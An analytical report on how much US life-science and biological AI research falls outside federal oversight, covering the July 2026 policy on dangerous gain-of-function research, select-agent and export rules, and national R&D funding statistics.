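# How much US life-science and biological AI research lies outside federal oversight

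## Which rules follow federal money, and what it means to be outside them

The United States has no general law on the safety and security of biological research. Congress has passed laws on a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, but most other federal rules on risky life-science research apply to scientists as a condition of the federal grants and contracts they accept. A university virologist with a federal grant must therefore follow rules that do not bind a company scientist who runs the same experiment with investors' money. The same difference exists in work on biological AI models, which are machine-learning models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological properties.

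No official figure shows how much American research lies beyond the rules. The Congressional Research Service (2024), in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, found only limited data on high-risk research at institutions and companies without federal research funding. The amount is also hard to measure because "beyond the rules" has more than one meaning, and each requires a different count.

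### How a funding condition works

Federal agencies write many policies and guidance documents that lack the force of law. An agency can make such a document binding on anyone who accepts a grant by including it in the grant's terms and conditions. If the recipient breaks the terms, the agency can withdraw funding or refuse it in future. Funding-linked oversight consists of rules that bind in this way.

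In 2014, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused federal funding for selected experiments that gave new or enhanced abilities to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), one institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying projects that it believed fell under the pause. The pause could not stop work at laboratories funded entirely by private money. Federal funding does not guarantee oversight either, because each agency has to set up its own review process. After OSTP issued guidance in 2017 on reviewing such research, only the Department of Health and Human Services developed a matching process.

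A funding condition can also apply to research that the government does not fund. The NIH Guidelines, which set safety practices for work with recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, are a condition of NIH awards, but they can apply across an entire institution, including to experiments that NIH does not fund. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a replacement with a much wider scope, which would include toxins, prions and unmodified agents that cause human disease. Like the current Guidelines, the replacement would apply to institutions that NIH supports.

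### Rules that apply whoever pays

The main exception to the pattern is the select agent program, which rests on statutes from 2002. The current regulations, *Select Agents and Toxins* (eCFR, 2005), bar anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent or toxin without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. They apply to companies and sole proprietorships as well as universities and government agencies. Registered entities must have written safety and security plans and may be inspected, and people with access undergo security checks. The health department's Inspector General can impose civil penalties for violations.

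The program covers only the agents on its list, which includes Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is not listed unless researchers have deliberately given it virulence factors from the original SARS virus. A privately financed laboratory that makes an unlisted virus more transmissible therefore does not need to register, so long as the product is not itself a listed agent. Small quantities of toxin are exempt from most of the requirements; for botulinum neurotoxin, the limit is one milligram per investigator at any time.

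Export controls also apply regardless of who funds the research. The Commerce Department restricts exports of certain pathogens, toxins and related technology, and the Federal Register (2023) shows that nearly all of these controls follow the Australia Group, an arrangement among 43 members to keep such items out of weapons programs. Under guidance from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2011), sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export and may require a license, unless the work qualifies as fundamental research. Proprietary company information can fail that test, so a firm may face tighter rules than a university that publishes its results. Export controls govern who receives materials and knowledge, but they do not determine whether an experiment should take place.

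The Congressional Research Service (2025) concluded in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* that federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research unless it involves select agents.

### The July 2026 policy

The main rule tied to federal funding is now the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026), dated July 20, 2026 and released on July 28. It carries out a May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025).

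The new policy replaced a series of earlier ones. Policies from 2012 and 2014 set out how federal agencies and research institutions should oversee "dual use research of concern" (legitimate research whose results someone could readily turn to harm), and guidance from 2017 covered federally funded work on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy combined them and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, the day after the president signed the order that led to its replacement.

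The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. To meet the definition, research with a biological agent must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's consequences more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms," built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of immunization against it;
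3. making the agent resistant to useful medical or agricultural treatments or preventives, or better able to evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it;
5. altering the range of hosts or tissues that it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

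The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences," such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or serious trade losses in an important farm commodity. This definition is somewhat wider than the executive order's, which required that the research "seek or achieve" an outcome and mentioned only human hosts in its sixth item.

A second category, potential DGOF research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to the same kind of societal harm. Work counts as "potential" if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood." An agency may fund such work only after a single government-wide body has reviewed it and made a recommendation. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's notice on the new policy, kept projects already flagged as potential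 DGOF on hold until the agency had set its own requirements, but the hold did not apply to equivalent privately funded projects.

Any count of DGOF research will be imprecise because these definitions are vague. The 2024 policy started from named agents and categories of pathogen, which a researcher could look up. The new approach centers on the possible consequences of the work, as *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same experiment. Even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists (2026).

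### Who must comply

The policy binds federal agencies that conduct or support life-science research, lead scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science funds, and every research institution that receives such funds. "Research institution" includes universities, government bodies, and any corporation, company, partnership or other legal entity that conducts life-science research, so a biotechnology firm with a federal life-science grant has the same institutional duties as a university with one. "Life sciences research" expressly includes bioinformatics, so a grant for computational biology can bring its recipient within the policy.

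An institution that takes federal money must check all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever funds each project. It must train its researchers every year and name an official contact for DGOF matters. It must also have a way to identify high-risk work that lacks federal support, and report that work annually to its main federal life-science funder. It also needs a review committee of at least five members with suitable expertise, but the text is inconsistent about which institutions need one. The CITI Program, which provides compliance training, notes that one passage limits the requirement to institutions whose federally funded research has DGOF potential, while another extends it to any institution with federal life-science funding.

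Institutions have strong reason to follow such conditions because a violation can end their current federal funding and make them ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for federal money. A large medical school could lose far more than the value of any one project.

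None of this applies directly to an institution without federal funding. If it conducts the kinds of research described, the policy says only that it is "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and that failing to do so may affect its later eligibility for federal funding and contracts. That warning might influence a young company that hopes to win a government contract, but it gives a firm that never expects to apply little reason for caution. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research by American entities would require further statutory action, and that a strategy for privately funded work remains unfinished.

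The rules therefore sort research into covered, partly covered and uncovered projects:

| Status | Who pays, and where | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Covered project | Federal money pays for the work | The full rules, including the ban on DGOF research and outside review of potential DGOF research |
| Partly covered project | No federal money, at an institution that receives federal life-science funds | The institution must evaluate the project and report it if it is high-risk |
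| Uncovered project | No federal money, at an institution without federal life-science funds | Nothing; equivalent oversight is a recommendation |

The middle row is a minimum, and practice may be stricter. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, for example, says potential DGOF work must go to the university's review committee, with no exception for private funding. The executive order might go further. It calls for recipients to certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" certain research that fails to comply with the order, but the wording leaves unclear whether this covers all DGOF research or only research in foreign countries. On the broader reading, a university could endanger its grants by hosting privately funded DGOF work in the US. The 2026 policy does not repeat the certification in its own list of award terms, though it leaves the order in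 force.

### Research done entirely on computers

The source of money matters much less for in silico research, which is done entirely on computers. The policy does not prohibit this research, even when scientists build models or software to design novel biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern," meaning that it is conducted in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The policy therefore does not prohibit a computational project that a domestic team carries out wholly within the United States, whether or not the project has a federal grant.

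The policy can apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the computer has designed. Suppose a university team uses a biological AI model to design changes to a virus that would help it escape existing immunity. The design work alone is permissible. If the team then seeks a federal grant to build the altered virus, and the work would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research, the policy applies to the proposal. The plan to create or modify an agent is enough, so the team must raise the issue before the virus exists. But if the team publishes its design and a company with no federal life-science funding builds the virus, the policy only encourages the company to comply (though the select agent rules would still apply to a listed virus).

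It is less clear whether a federally funded institution must treat a purely computational project as potential DGOF research for internal purposes. The institution must evaluate all of its life-science research, including bioinformatics. Yet both DGOF categories require research "with a biological agent," which the policy defines as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of one. On a plain reading, that definition does not cover a model or a sequence file.

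The 2024 policy also left computational work outside its requirements, but it encouraged institutions to oversee models that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents, regardless of who funded them. The 2026 text has no equivalent passage, but OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous biological projects.

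Wet-lab research without federal money can fall outside rules that would otherwise apply to it. Those rules mostly do not apply to model building, even when it is federally funded. A finding that companies pay for most biological AI models would therefore not show that federal rules would restrain those models if the government paid for them.

### Three different shares

"The share of research outside federal oversight" could mean at least three things. To separate them, let C, P and U be the amounts of covered, partly covered and uncovered life-science research in the country, all in the same unit.

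- The share without federal money is (P + U) / (C + P + U).
- The share at institutions without federal life-science money is U / (C + P + U).
- The share of pathogen-relevant research at such institutions uses the second formula, but includes only work with disease-causing agents, or on their properties, that oversight of high-risk biology is meant to catch.

The first share is always at least as large as the second because it includes everything in the second plus the partly covered projects. The third can be larger or smaller than either because it depends on where pathogen work is done.

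An invented example with four laboratories, each at a different institution, makes the differences concrete.

| Laboratory | Who pays | Does the institution receive federal life-science funds? | Annual spending | Pathogen-relevant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State university laboratory | Federal agencies | Yes | $40 million | $12 million |
| Private university laboratory | A foundation | Yes, for other laboratories | $20 million | $5 million |
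| Cancer-drug company | Its own revenue | No | $30 million | None |
| Vaccine start-up | Venture investors | No | $10 million | $8 million |

Here, $60 million of the $100 million comes from non-federal sources, so the first share is 60 percent. The company and the start-up together spend $40 million, so the second share is 40 percent. Of the $25 million in pathogen-relevant work, only the start-up's $8 million is at an institution without federal life-science money, so the third share is 32 percent. A headline could accurately give any of these figures as the share of research "outside" the federal rules, as long as it specified which rules.

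Small changes can affect the three shares differently. If the cancer-drug company redirected $25 million of its budget to antiviral research on live viruses, the third share would rise to 66 percent and the first two would stay the same. If instead the start-up replaced $200,000 of its investors' money with a federal life-science grant, the first share would fall only from 60 to 59.8 percent. But the start-up would now have an institution's duties across all its research, so the second share would fall to 30 percent and the third to zero. Because a modest grant can change an entire company's status, total spending is a poor guide to how many institutions the policy reaches.

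None of these shares measures DGOF research. The third is closer to the policy's concern than the first two, but it still covers much more research than the policy is meant to stop. Most pathogen-relevant work, such as testing an ordinary vaccine, need not involve anything close to the seven outcomes.

### Funders, performers and units

Official statistics usually sort research by funder (the organization that pays) or performer (the organization that carries out the work), and rarely by its status under the policy. When a drug company sponsors a study at a university, the company is the funder and the university is the performer. If the university also receives federal life-science funds, the study is partly covered, but classifying it as "business-funded" or "university-performed" is not enough to establish that.

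Data on funders come closest to measuring the first share, but counting dollars can give a different result from counting projects. A project that combines a federal grant with foundation money is federally funded and therefore covered, while the foundation's dollars still appear in the non-federal total. Data on performers come closer to the second share, but only if we also know which performers receive federal life-science money. In the original example, companies perform 40 percent of the research, which happens to equal the uncovered share. After the start-up accepts its small grant, companies still perform 40 percent but only 30 percent is uncovered, so treating all private-sector research as outside oversight would overstate the gap.

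The choice of unit also matters. Counting dollars gives the most weight to expensive work, which is not necessarily the most dangerous. A large clinical trial may cost far more than a small virology project that deserves closer scrutiny. Counting laboratories gives each the same weight regardless of size, and what counts as one laboratory is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that one entity in the select agent program may have several facilities, each with several laboratories. Under the eCFR text, a certificate covers one physical location, which may be a single room or a group of buildings.

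Published studies are easier to find, but a company can keep its results private, and one productive group may account for dozens of papers. AI models are also hard to count because a developer may release many versions of one system and other groups may adapt it at little cost. A share in one of these units can't be converted into a share in another at a fixed rate. For instance, counting the four laboratories instead of their dollars raises the share without federal money from 60 to 75 percent and the share at institutions without federal life-science money from 40 to 50 percent.

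## Who pays for US medical research: national totals since the 1990s

About three-quarters of the money spent on medical and health research in the United States in 2020 came from nonfederal sources. Because this estimate sorts spending by funder, it is close to the share of research done without federal money, but it is a much weaker guide to the share done at institutions that receive no federal life-science money.

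Two groups have produced long-running national estimates. One is a team led by the neurologists and analysts Hamilton Moses and Ray Dorsey, who published in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. The other is Research!America, an alliance that promotes medical research and argues for larger federal research budgets. Both cover research and development (R&D), from basic laboratory science to the testing of finished products. Their methods differ enough that joining their figures into one series creates changes that never happened.

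### The JAMA estimates, 1994 to 2012

Moses, Dorsey and colleagues published estimates in 2005, 2010 and 2015. For the 2010 study, they combined data from government, trade organizations and companies' financial reports, according to a University of Rochester release carried by Medical Xpress (2010). They counted psychology and all life-science research except agricultural science, HMP Global Learning Network reported. This exclusion matters for oversight because the July 2026 policy also covers agents that could devastate livestock or crops.

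The 2005 study found that industry paid for 57 percent of biomedical research in 2003. NIH paid for 28 percent, other federal agencies 5 percent, state and local government 5 percent and nonprofits 4 percent, according to *Review and Analysis of Publication Trends over Three Decades*. Federal agencies together paid for about 33 percent. After inflation, total spending doubled from 1994 to 2003. Federal funding also roughly doubled, and the shares barely changed. Industry spending grew by 8.1 percent a year over the period, according to MDedge, while the total grew by 7.8 percent. At those rates, industry's share would have been about 56 percent in 1994.

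In the second study, industry paid for 58 percent of research in 2007 and the federal government for 33 percent. Between 2003 and 2007, industry funding rose by 25 percent after inflation, federal funding by 0.7 percent and the total by 14 percent. These growth rates imply that industry paid for about 53 percent of research in 2003 and the federal government for about 37 percent, so industry's share rose by about five points in four years. The team had earlier published an industry share of 57 percent for 2003, which would mean almost no change by 2007, but it probably revised its data for 2003 in the second study. Spending grew fastest among makers of medical devices, at 59 percent, and biotechnology companies, at 41 percent, compared with 14 percent for pharmaceutical companies.

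The 2015 study used public data from 1994 to 2012 on who pays for medical research and who carries it out (Medical Xpress, 2015). It found that industry's share of funding grew from 46 percent in 1994 to 58 percent in 2012, according to HealthDay's *Research Funding Wanes in the United States, Grows Globally*. The 2005 study implies a 1994 share about ten points higher, for reasons that are unclear. Using that starting figure would reduce industry's gain over the 18 years from 12 points to about two.

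The 2015 study's growth rates show more clearly when the balance of funding shifted. Total funding grew by 6 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 0.8 percent a year from 2004 to 2012. NIH funding grew by 7.3 percent a year in the first period and shrank by 1.8 percent a year in the second, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *New Analysis Shows Decrease in US Medical Research Investment*. At those rates, NIH's share of all funding would have risen by about an eighth in the first period and fallen by about a fifth in the second. Much of the later shift toward private money came from shrinking public funding, and companies would have gained share even if their own budgets had grown slowly.

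### How Research!America assembles its totals

Research!America's older estimates were deliberately generous. Its *2004 Investment in U.S. Health Research* put the total at $109 billion, with $37.9 billion from federal agencies, $12.0 billion from universities, states, charities and research institutes, and the remaining $59 billion or so, 54 percent, from industry. The industry figure included $7.4 billion that drug companies spent abroad, and without it industry's share falls to 51 percent. The university figure covered institutional spending on all of science and engineering, not just medicine. Research!America also described its 2008 total as an upper limit.

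Research!America later adopted a different method, which the consulting firm TEConomy Partners carried out. Its *U.S. Investments in Medical and Health Research and Development* (2016) covered 2013 to 2015. A later edition covered 2013 to 2016, and the January 2022 edition covered 2016 to 2020.

TEConomy starts with a business survey run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal office responsible for the main US surveys of R&D spending. It takes the figures for drug companies and makers of medical equipment, adds part of the spending by firms that specialize in scientific R&D, and adds health research by companies in other industries, such as software. Because survey results arrive late, TEConomy extrapolates figures for the most recent years from companies' annual financial filings. Figures for federal spending come mainly from NIH budget records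 and an NCSES survey of agencies. Estimates for foundations and charities rely on tax filings and grant databases.

The series sorts spending by funder, so the industry total excludes government money that companies receive. It covers research done in the United States, though editions through 2016 also included some grants American foundations made abroad.

The table gives each edition's industry and federal shares, calculated from its dollar totals. The remainder comes from universities and research institutes, foundations, charities and state governments. In the older editions, it also includes local governments.

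| Year | 2013–2015 edition: industry / federal | 2013–2016 edition: industry / federal | 2016–2020 edition: industry / federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 64.0% / 24.0% | 65.2% / 23.4% | |
| 2014 | 64.6% / 23.3% | 65.4% / 23.2% | |
| 2015 | 64.7% / 22.6% | 67.1% / 21.9% | |
| 2016 | | 67.4% / 21.9% | 65.7% / 23.2% |
| 2017 | | | 65.7% / 22.9% |
| 2018 | | | 66.9% / 22.6% |
| 2019 | | | 66.9% / 23.3% |
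| 2020 | | | 66.0% / 25.1% |

These figures do not continue the JAMA series. The last JAMA estimate put industry's share at 58 percent in 2012, and Research!America's first put it at 64 percent in 2013, an implausible increase for one year. Part of the gap arises because Research!America includes health research by software firms and other companies outside the medical industry. Without them, industry's 2013 share would be about 62 percent, so other differences in method must account for the rest.

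### The apparent jump in 2016

Industry's share rose by 0.3 points between 2015 and 2016, from 67.1 to 67.4 percent, according to the second edition in the table. The first edition put the 2015 share at 64.7 percent, so comparing that figure with the second edition's 2016 figure gives a rise of 2.7 points, of which 2.4 come from the revision.

The restatement was large because the first edition had business survey data only through 2013 and projected company spending for 2014 and 2015. With newer data, TEConomy raised its estimate of 2015 industry spending by $5.8 billion. It also cut its estimate for foundations by $2.1 billion, which increased industry's share further.

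The January 2022 edition then reversed much of the change. It lowered the estimate of industry spending by $2.6 billion and raised the estimates of federal spending by $2.4 billion and of research institutions' own spending by $1.5 billion, which put industry's 2016 share at 65.7 percent. Most of the federal increase came from NIH, for which the new edition used total obligations (the money the agency had committed to spend).

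Switching between editions can't explain the rise from 65.4 to 67.1 percent between 2014 and 2015, because both figures come from the same edition. The rise could be real, but the 2016 figure was later corrected by just as much, so a change of one or two points is weak evidence of a real shift.

### What COVID-19 money did to 2020

In 2020, total spending reached $245.1 billion. Industry spent $161.8 billion, its highest amount in the series, and federal agencies spent $61.5 billion. Industry's share fell by about one percentage point because federal spending grew 19 percent that year, while industry spending grew 9 percent.

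Two pandemic items account for most of the $9.8 billion federal increase. Congress gave NIH $3.6 billion in supplemental funds. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that pays for the development of vaccines and treatments for health emergencies, increased its investment from $562 million to $4.06 billion.

Subtracting the NIH supplement and BARDA's increase gives industry 68 percent of the 2020 total and the federal government just under 23 percent. Without the emergency money, the private share would probably have continued its slow rise. The 68 percent is somewhat too high because the calculation removes federal pandemic spending but not what companies spent on COVID-19 from their own funds.

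Much of BARDA's money went to drug companies, and the series counts it as federal even though companies did the work. If a company receives federal life-science money like this, the 2026 policy would also partly cover its privately funded projects.

### How medicine compares with all research

Business's share of funding has grown more in American research as a whole than in medical research. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* covers R&D in all fields from 1953 to 2024, with estimated figures for 2024. Business overtook the federal government as the largest funder in the 1980s. In 2024, business funded an estimated $592 billion of the $792 billion total (75 percent) and the federal government funded $148 billion (19 percent), in constant 2017 dollars.

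Adjusted for inflation, federal funding fell from $110 billion in 1987 to $92 billion in 2000, rose to $142 billion by 2009, and was only slightly higher in 2024. Business funding grew much faster in recent years. Business paid for about 67 percent of all R&D in 2014, 69 percent in 2016, 73 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2022. We calculated these shares by starting with NCSES's 2024 totals and subtracting the annual changes it reports.

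From 2016 to 2020, business's share of research funding rose by nearly four percentage points across all fields combined, but industry's share of medical research funding rose by less than half a point. The federal government paid for about 23 percent of both in 2016. By 2020, it paid for 25 percent of medical research but only 21 percent of research overall. The 75 percent figure for business therefore reflects software, electronics and other industries, and overstates private companies' part in medicine.

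Even across all fields, the share has recently stopped rising. Business funding grew by $17 billion, or 3 percent, between 2023 and 2024, while federal funding grew by almost 5 percent. The 2024 estimates rely heavily on what companies and agencies expected to spend rather than what they had recorded. The data also have a break in 2023, when some companies stopped reporting expenses that did not meet the definition of R&D. That change lowered measured business spending, so it may account for some of the pause between 2022 and 2023. It can't explain the difference in growth between 2023 and 2024, since both years use the revised reporting.

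### Whether the private share keeps growing

According to the national totals, companies spend more dollars on medical research than they used to. The totals don't support the common claim that private money pays for a growing share of biology, which would require companies to increase their spending faster than other funders do.

The biggest change in who pays came before the JAMA estimates begin. In the 1960s and 1970s, the federal government consistently spent more than twice as much on health R&D as industry, according to *Pharmaceutical R&D*, a 1993 report by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. Drug companies began increasing their spending sharply in the early 1980s, which raised industry's share of the total.

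The later record looks like this, with each row drawn from a single study or edition:

| Period | Industry's spending | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | Doubled after inflation | Almost flat, from about 56% to 57% |
| 2003–2007 | Up 25% after inflation | Up, from about 53% to 58% |
| 2013–2016 | Up 25%, not adjusted for inflation | Up, from 65.2% to 67.4%; a later edition lowered the 2016 figure to 65.7% |
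| 2016–2019 | Up 31%, not adjusted for inflation | Up slightly, from 65.7% to 66.9% |
| 2019–2020 | Up 9%, not adjusted for inflation | Down, from 66.9% to 66.0% |

Every row shows growth in dollars, although combined NIH and industry spending fell by almost 2 percent after inflation between 2007 and 2008. The share clearly grew in the 1980s and again after 2003, when federal funding stagnated. The evidence for the decade from 1994 conflicts. The 2005 study implies a flat share, while the 2015 study's lower starting point allows for a substantial rise.

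After 2013, industry's share mostly stays within two points of 66 percent, and revisions to the data are as large as the changes in the share. Large increases in private spending can leave the share almost unchanged, as happened from 2016 to 2020. Industry's annual spending rose by $48.5 billion (43 percent) and the federal government's by $21.4 billion (53 percent). Industry's share rose by only 0.3 points because it supplied two-thirds of the new money, about the same proportion as before.

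Recent cuts to federal grants could raise the private share even if no company starts a new project. If a company expands, the amount of uncovered research in the country may grow. But if NIH cuts a university's grant, a covered project may end, or it may continue on other money and become partly covered while the university keeps some federal life-science funding.

### From private dollars to uncovered research

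The non-federal three-quarters of medical research includes much work at institutions that the 2026 policy binds. In 2020, universities, research institutes and independent hospitals spent $16.8 billion of their own money, 6.9 percent of the national total. TEConomy identified the institutes and hospitals through NIH's grant database and included only hospitals with at least $5 million in NIH funding. The policy therefore almost certainly covers some of the research that these organizations pay for themselves. The same is true of most state funding, since more than four-fifths of it went to colleges and universities.

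That leaves industry's 66 percent, which is roughly a ceiling on the share of medical research dollars at institutions without federal life-science money. The actual share is lower, because companies sponsor studies at universities and some accept federal funds themselves. The difference can't be calculated from the series because it doesn't separate federal contractors' spending from that of other companies.

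Not all of industry's money is relevant to pathogens. Biopharmaceutical companies provided $122.2 billion of industry's $161.8 billion in 2020. The remaining quarter came from medical technology firms, health care services, and companies in other sectors such as software. A large portion of the biopharmaceutical money pays for late-stage clinical trials rather than laboratory work on pathogens.

*Financing of U.S. Biomedical Research and New Drug Approvals across Therapeutic Areas* (Dorsey, Thompson and colleagues, 2009), an older study by the JAMA team, divided spending from 1995 to 2005 by field of medicine. It assigned NIH money according to the mission of each institute and company money according to the products that firms sold or were developing. In 2005, the pharmaceutical industry paid for 80 percent of endocrine research, which includes diabetes. Industry also paid for most biomedical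 research overall, but NIH paid for 54 percent of research on infectious diseases other than HIV and 59 percent of research on HIV.

Dorsey and colleagues attributed the difference to companies having too little financial incentive to invest, because preventing an infection also benefits people who never buy the treatment. Total spending on infectious disease, including HIV, was $10.4 billion in 2005, about a fifth of the spending the study could assign to a field.

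The study's method may overstate NIH's share. It counted the non-HIV budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases as infectious disease research, although the institute also studies allergies. Of the biotechnology companies outside the main drug industry association, it included only the ten largest, and its product categories excluded biologicals, a class that includes vaccines. But it also left out federal agencies other than NIH, which would understate the government's total.

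The figures are also two decades old and predate the commercial success of COVID-19 vaccines, so the private share may have changed. Still, by this count, private funders paid for less than half of infectious disease research in 2005, when they paid for well over half of biomedical research overall. Applying the national figure of three-quarters to pathogen research would probably overstate how much of it lacks federal money.

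## What companies report: biotechnology in the federal business survey

Companies in the United States carried out $117.1 billion of biotechnology R&D in 2022 and paid for $95.0 billion of it themselves. Both figures come from the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which NCSES runs with the Census Bureau. Unlike Research!America's estimates, which draw on it, the survey groups R&D first by the company that does the work and then by who paid for it. Its biotechnology tables do not separate the companies that accept federal life-science money from those that don't.

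### How the survey produces its figures

The survey covers for-profit companies outside farming that have at least ten employees in the United States. For the 2023 edition, NCSES selected about 46,000 of 1,157,000 such companies. Around 21,000 of those selected had reported R&D before, and the other 25,000 came from the far larger group with no known R&D. Companies with the largest research budgets or payrolls enter the sample automatically. For most others, the chance of selection rises with size, and each answer is weighted by the inverse of that chance. A large drug company therefore represents only itself, while a small firm with a record of R&D may represent up to 20 companies.

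The law requires companies to respond, but 29 percent of those surveyed for 2023 sent nothing or too little to use. Big R&D spenders usually respond, which limits the effect of the missing companies. Among companies with known R&D, respondents accounted for 94 percent of the group's estimated size. Statisticians compensate for nonrespondents by giving more weight to similar companies that responded. They fill in blank answers using annual reports, a company's earlier responses, or ratios at comparable firms. About 70 percent of the 2023 R&D total comes from amounts that companies reported or data of similar quality.

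NCSES marks any figure if more than half of its value comes from these adjustments. In the 2022 biotechnology table, NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, the $117.1 billion total and the drug companies' part of it are unmarked. The $22.1 billion from outside funders and the estimate that about 3,040 companies did biotechnology R&D are both marked, so the dollar total is more reliable than the number of companies.

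The survey's ten-employee floor excludes most biotechnology companies but very little R&D spending. NCSES's *Companies performing or funding biotechnology technology R&D, by company size* lists 15,334 companies for 2021, about 10,500 of which had fewer than ten employees. Companies of that size performed only $5.7 billion of R&D in all fields in 2022, less than 1 percent of the business total, according to the National Science Board's *U.S. Business R&D*. The survey also leaves out companies that spent less than $50,000 on R&D. Including them in 2023 would have added about 4,500 companies but only $70 million. These omissions hardly affect a share measured in dollars, but they would seriously distort a count of laboratories that no federal agency oversees.

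The survey classifies R&D by industry and by technology area. NCSES gives each company one industry code, normally for the line of business in which it does the most domestic R&D. Companies also report how much of their R&D falls in certain technology areas, including biotechnology and AI. The $117.1 billion is the biotechnology total across all industries, so it includes work by food companies and instrument makers as well as drug companies. Drug companies performed $116.1 billion of R&D in 2022 and reported $87.3 billion of it as biotechnology, so the total excludes the rest of their R&D.

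The survey defines biotechnology by technique. Its examples include genetic engineering, large-scale DNA synthesis, protein engineering, vaccines, viral vectors, bioinformatics, industrial fermentation, biological bleaching and the use of genetic markers in breeding. The definition does not distinguish research on dangerous pathogens from research on enzymes for paper mills.

Some contract laboratories report little or no R&D because they record the cost of research for customers as a cost of sales. Analysts ask the largest of these companies to correct their answers but may miss smaller ones. This underreporting matters for biotechnology because companies that sell scientific R&D services received about 60 percent of the outside money.

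Some companies narrowed what they counted as R&D in 2023, and NCSES did not revise earlier years. The 2022 biotechnology total may therefore include spending that those companies would no longer report, and comparing 2022 with 2023 probably understates growth.

### Biotechnology spending since 2018

Biotechnology accounted for 17 percent of business R&D in 2022, and drug companies performed three-quarters of that biotechnology R&D, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2025). The table combines the 2022 results with NCSES's 2018, 2020 and 2021 figures. The last column is calculated from the totals.

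| Year | Biotechnology R&D | Paid for by the company | Paid for by others | Share of all business R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $62.9 billion | $48.9 billion | $13.9 billion | 14.3% |
| 2020 | $88.4 billion | $72.5 billion | $16.0 billion | 16.4% |
| 2021 | $102.5 billion | $81.6 billion | $20.9 billion | 17.0% |
| 2022 | $117.1 billion | $95.0 billion | $22.1 billion | 16.9% |

Biotechnology R&D spending rose by 86 percent in four years, without adjusting for inflation, while all business R&D rose by 57 percent. Most of the growth in biotechnology's share of business R&D came before 2021. The share of biotechnology spending that companies funded themselves grew from 78 to 81 percent, so outside funders did not drive the increase.

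Drug companies supplied about three-quarters of the growth in biotechnology R&D. Their biotechnology R&D rose from $46.0 billion in 2018 to $87.3 billion in 2022, while the rest of their R&D stayed just below $29 billion. They may have put the new money into products such as antibodies and gene therapies, or they may have applied the biotechnology label to work they once described differently. Relabeling would raise the biotechnology total without adding research outside federal oversight.

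Another part of the survey extends the trend to 2023. Companies divide their R&D among business activities, and a large company can report several. In NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, R&D on biotechnology-based drugs and biological products rose from $51.6 billion in 2022 to $56.8 billion in 2023, while biotechnology research services fell from $9.5 billion to $8.3 billion. Combined R&D in the two categories grew by almost 7 percent, despite the stricter reporting. These categories are narrower than the $117.1 billion total, so their growth only roughly indicates the change in biotechnology as a whole.

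In the same series, reported R&D on biotechnology-based drugs grew eightfold in ten years, from $7.1 billion in 2013. Some of the early growth probably came from companies moving existing work into that category, because 2013 was the first year they could choose it.

Total business R&D reached $765 billion in 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*. If biotechnology kept its 2022 share, it would account for about $130 billion of that.

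In 2022, about 70 companies, each with at least 10,000 domestic employees, performed 47 percent of biotechnology R&D, measured in dollars. Companies with 10 to 249 employees made up 80 percent of the companies in the table but performed only 17 percent of the R&D. If all the smaller companies were outside federal oversight and all the larger ones were covered because they had federal grants, 80 percent of companies but only 17 percent of R&D dollars would be outside oversight.

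### AI research and the missing overlap

Companies reported $37.0 billion of AI R&D in 2022, about 5 percent of all business R&D. Information companies, including software publishers, performed 43 percent of the AI R&D. Drug companies reported $218 million, or 0.2 percent of their R&D.

That small amount does not show how much AI research drug companies relied on. A company might report the cost of building a new machine-learning system as AI R&D but treat the purchase of an existing one as an ordinary cost of finding drugs. The industry codes add to the uncertainty because a start-up that trains models on protein sequences could count as a software publisher, a research services company or a drug company, depending on which line of business accounts for most of its R&D.

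The published tables give separate totals for AI and biotechnology, but no total for work that is both. Companies can report R&D in one area, several or none. A company that spends $10 million on an AI model that designs proteins could properly report the full amount under both headings. Adding the two national totals would then count the project twice, and the tables would not show which part of the $37.0 billion it belonged to.

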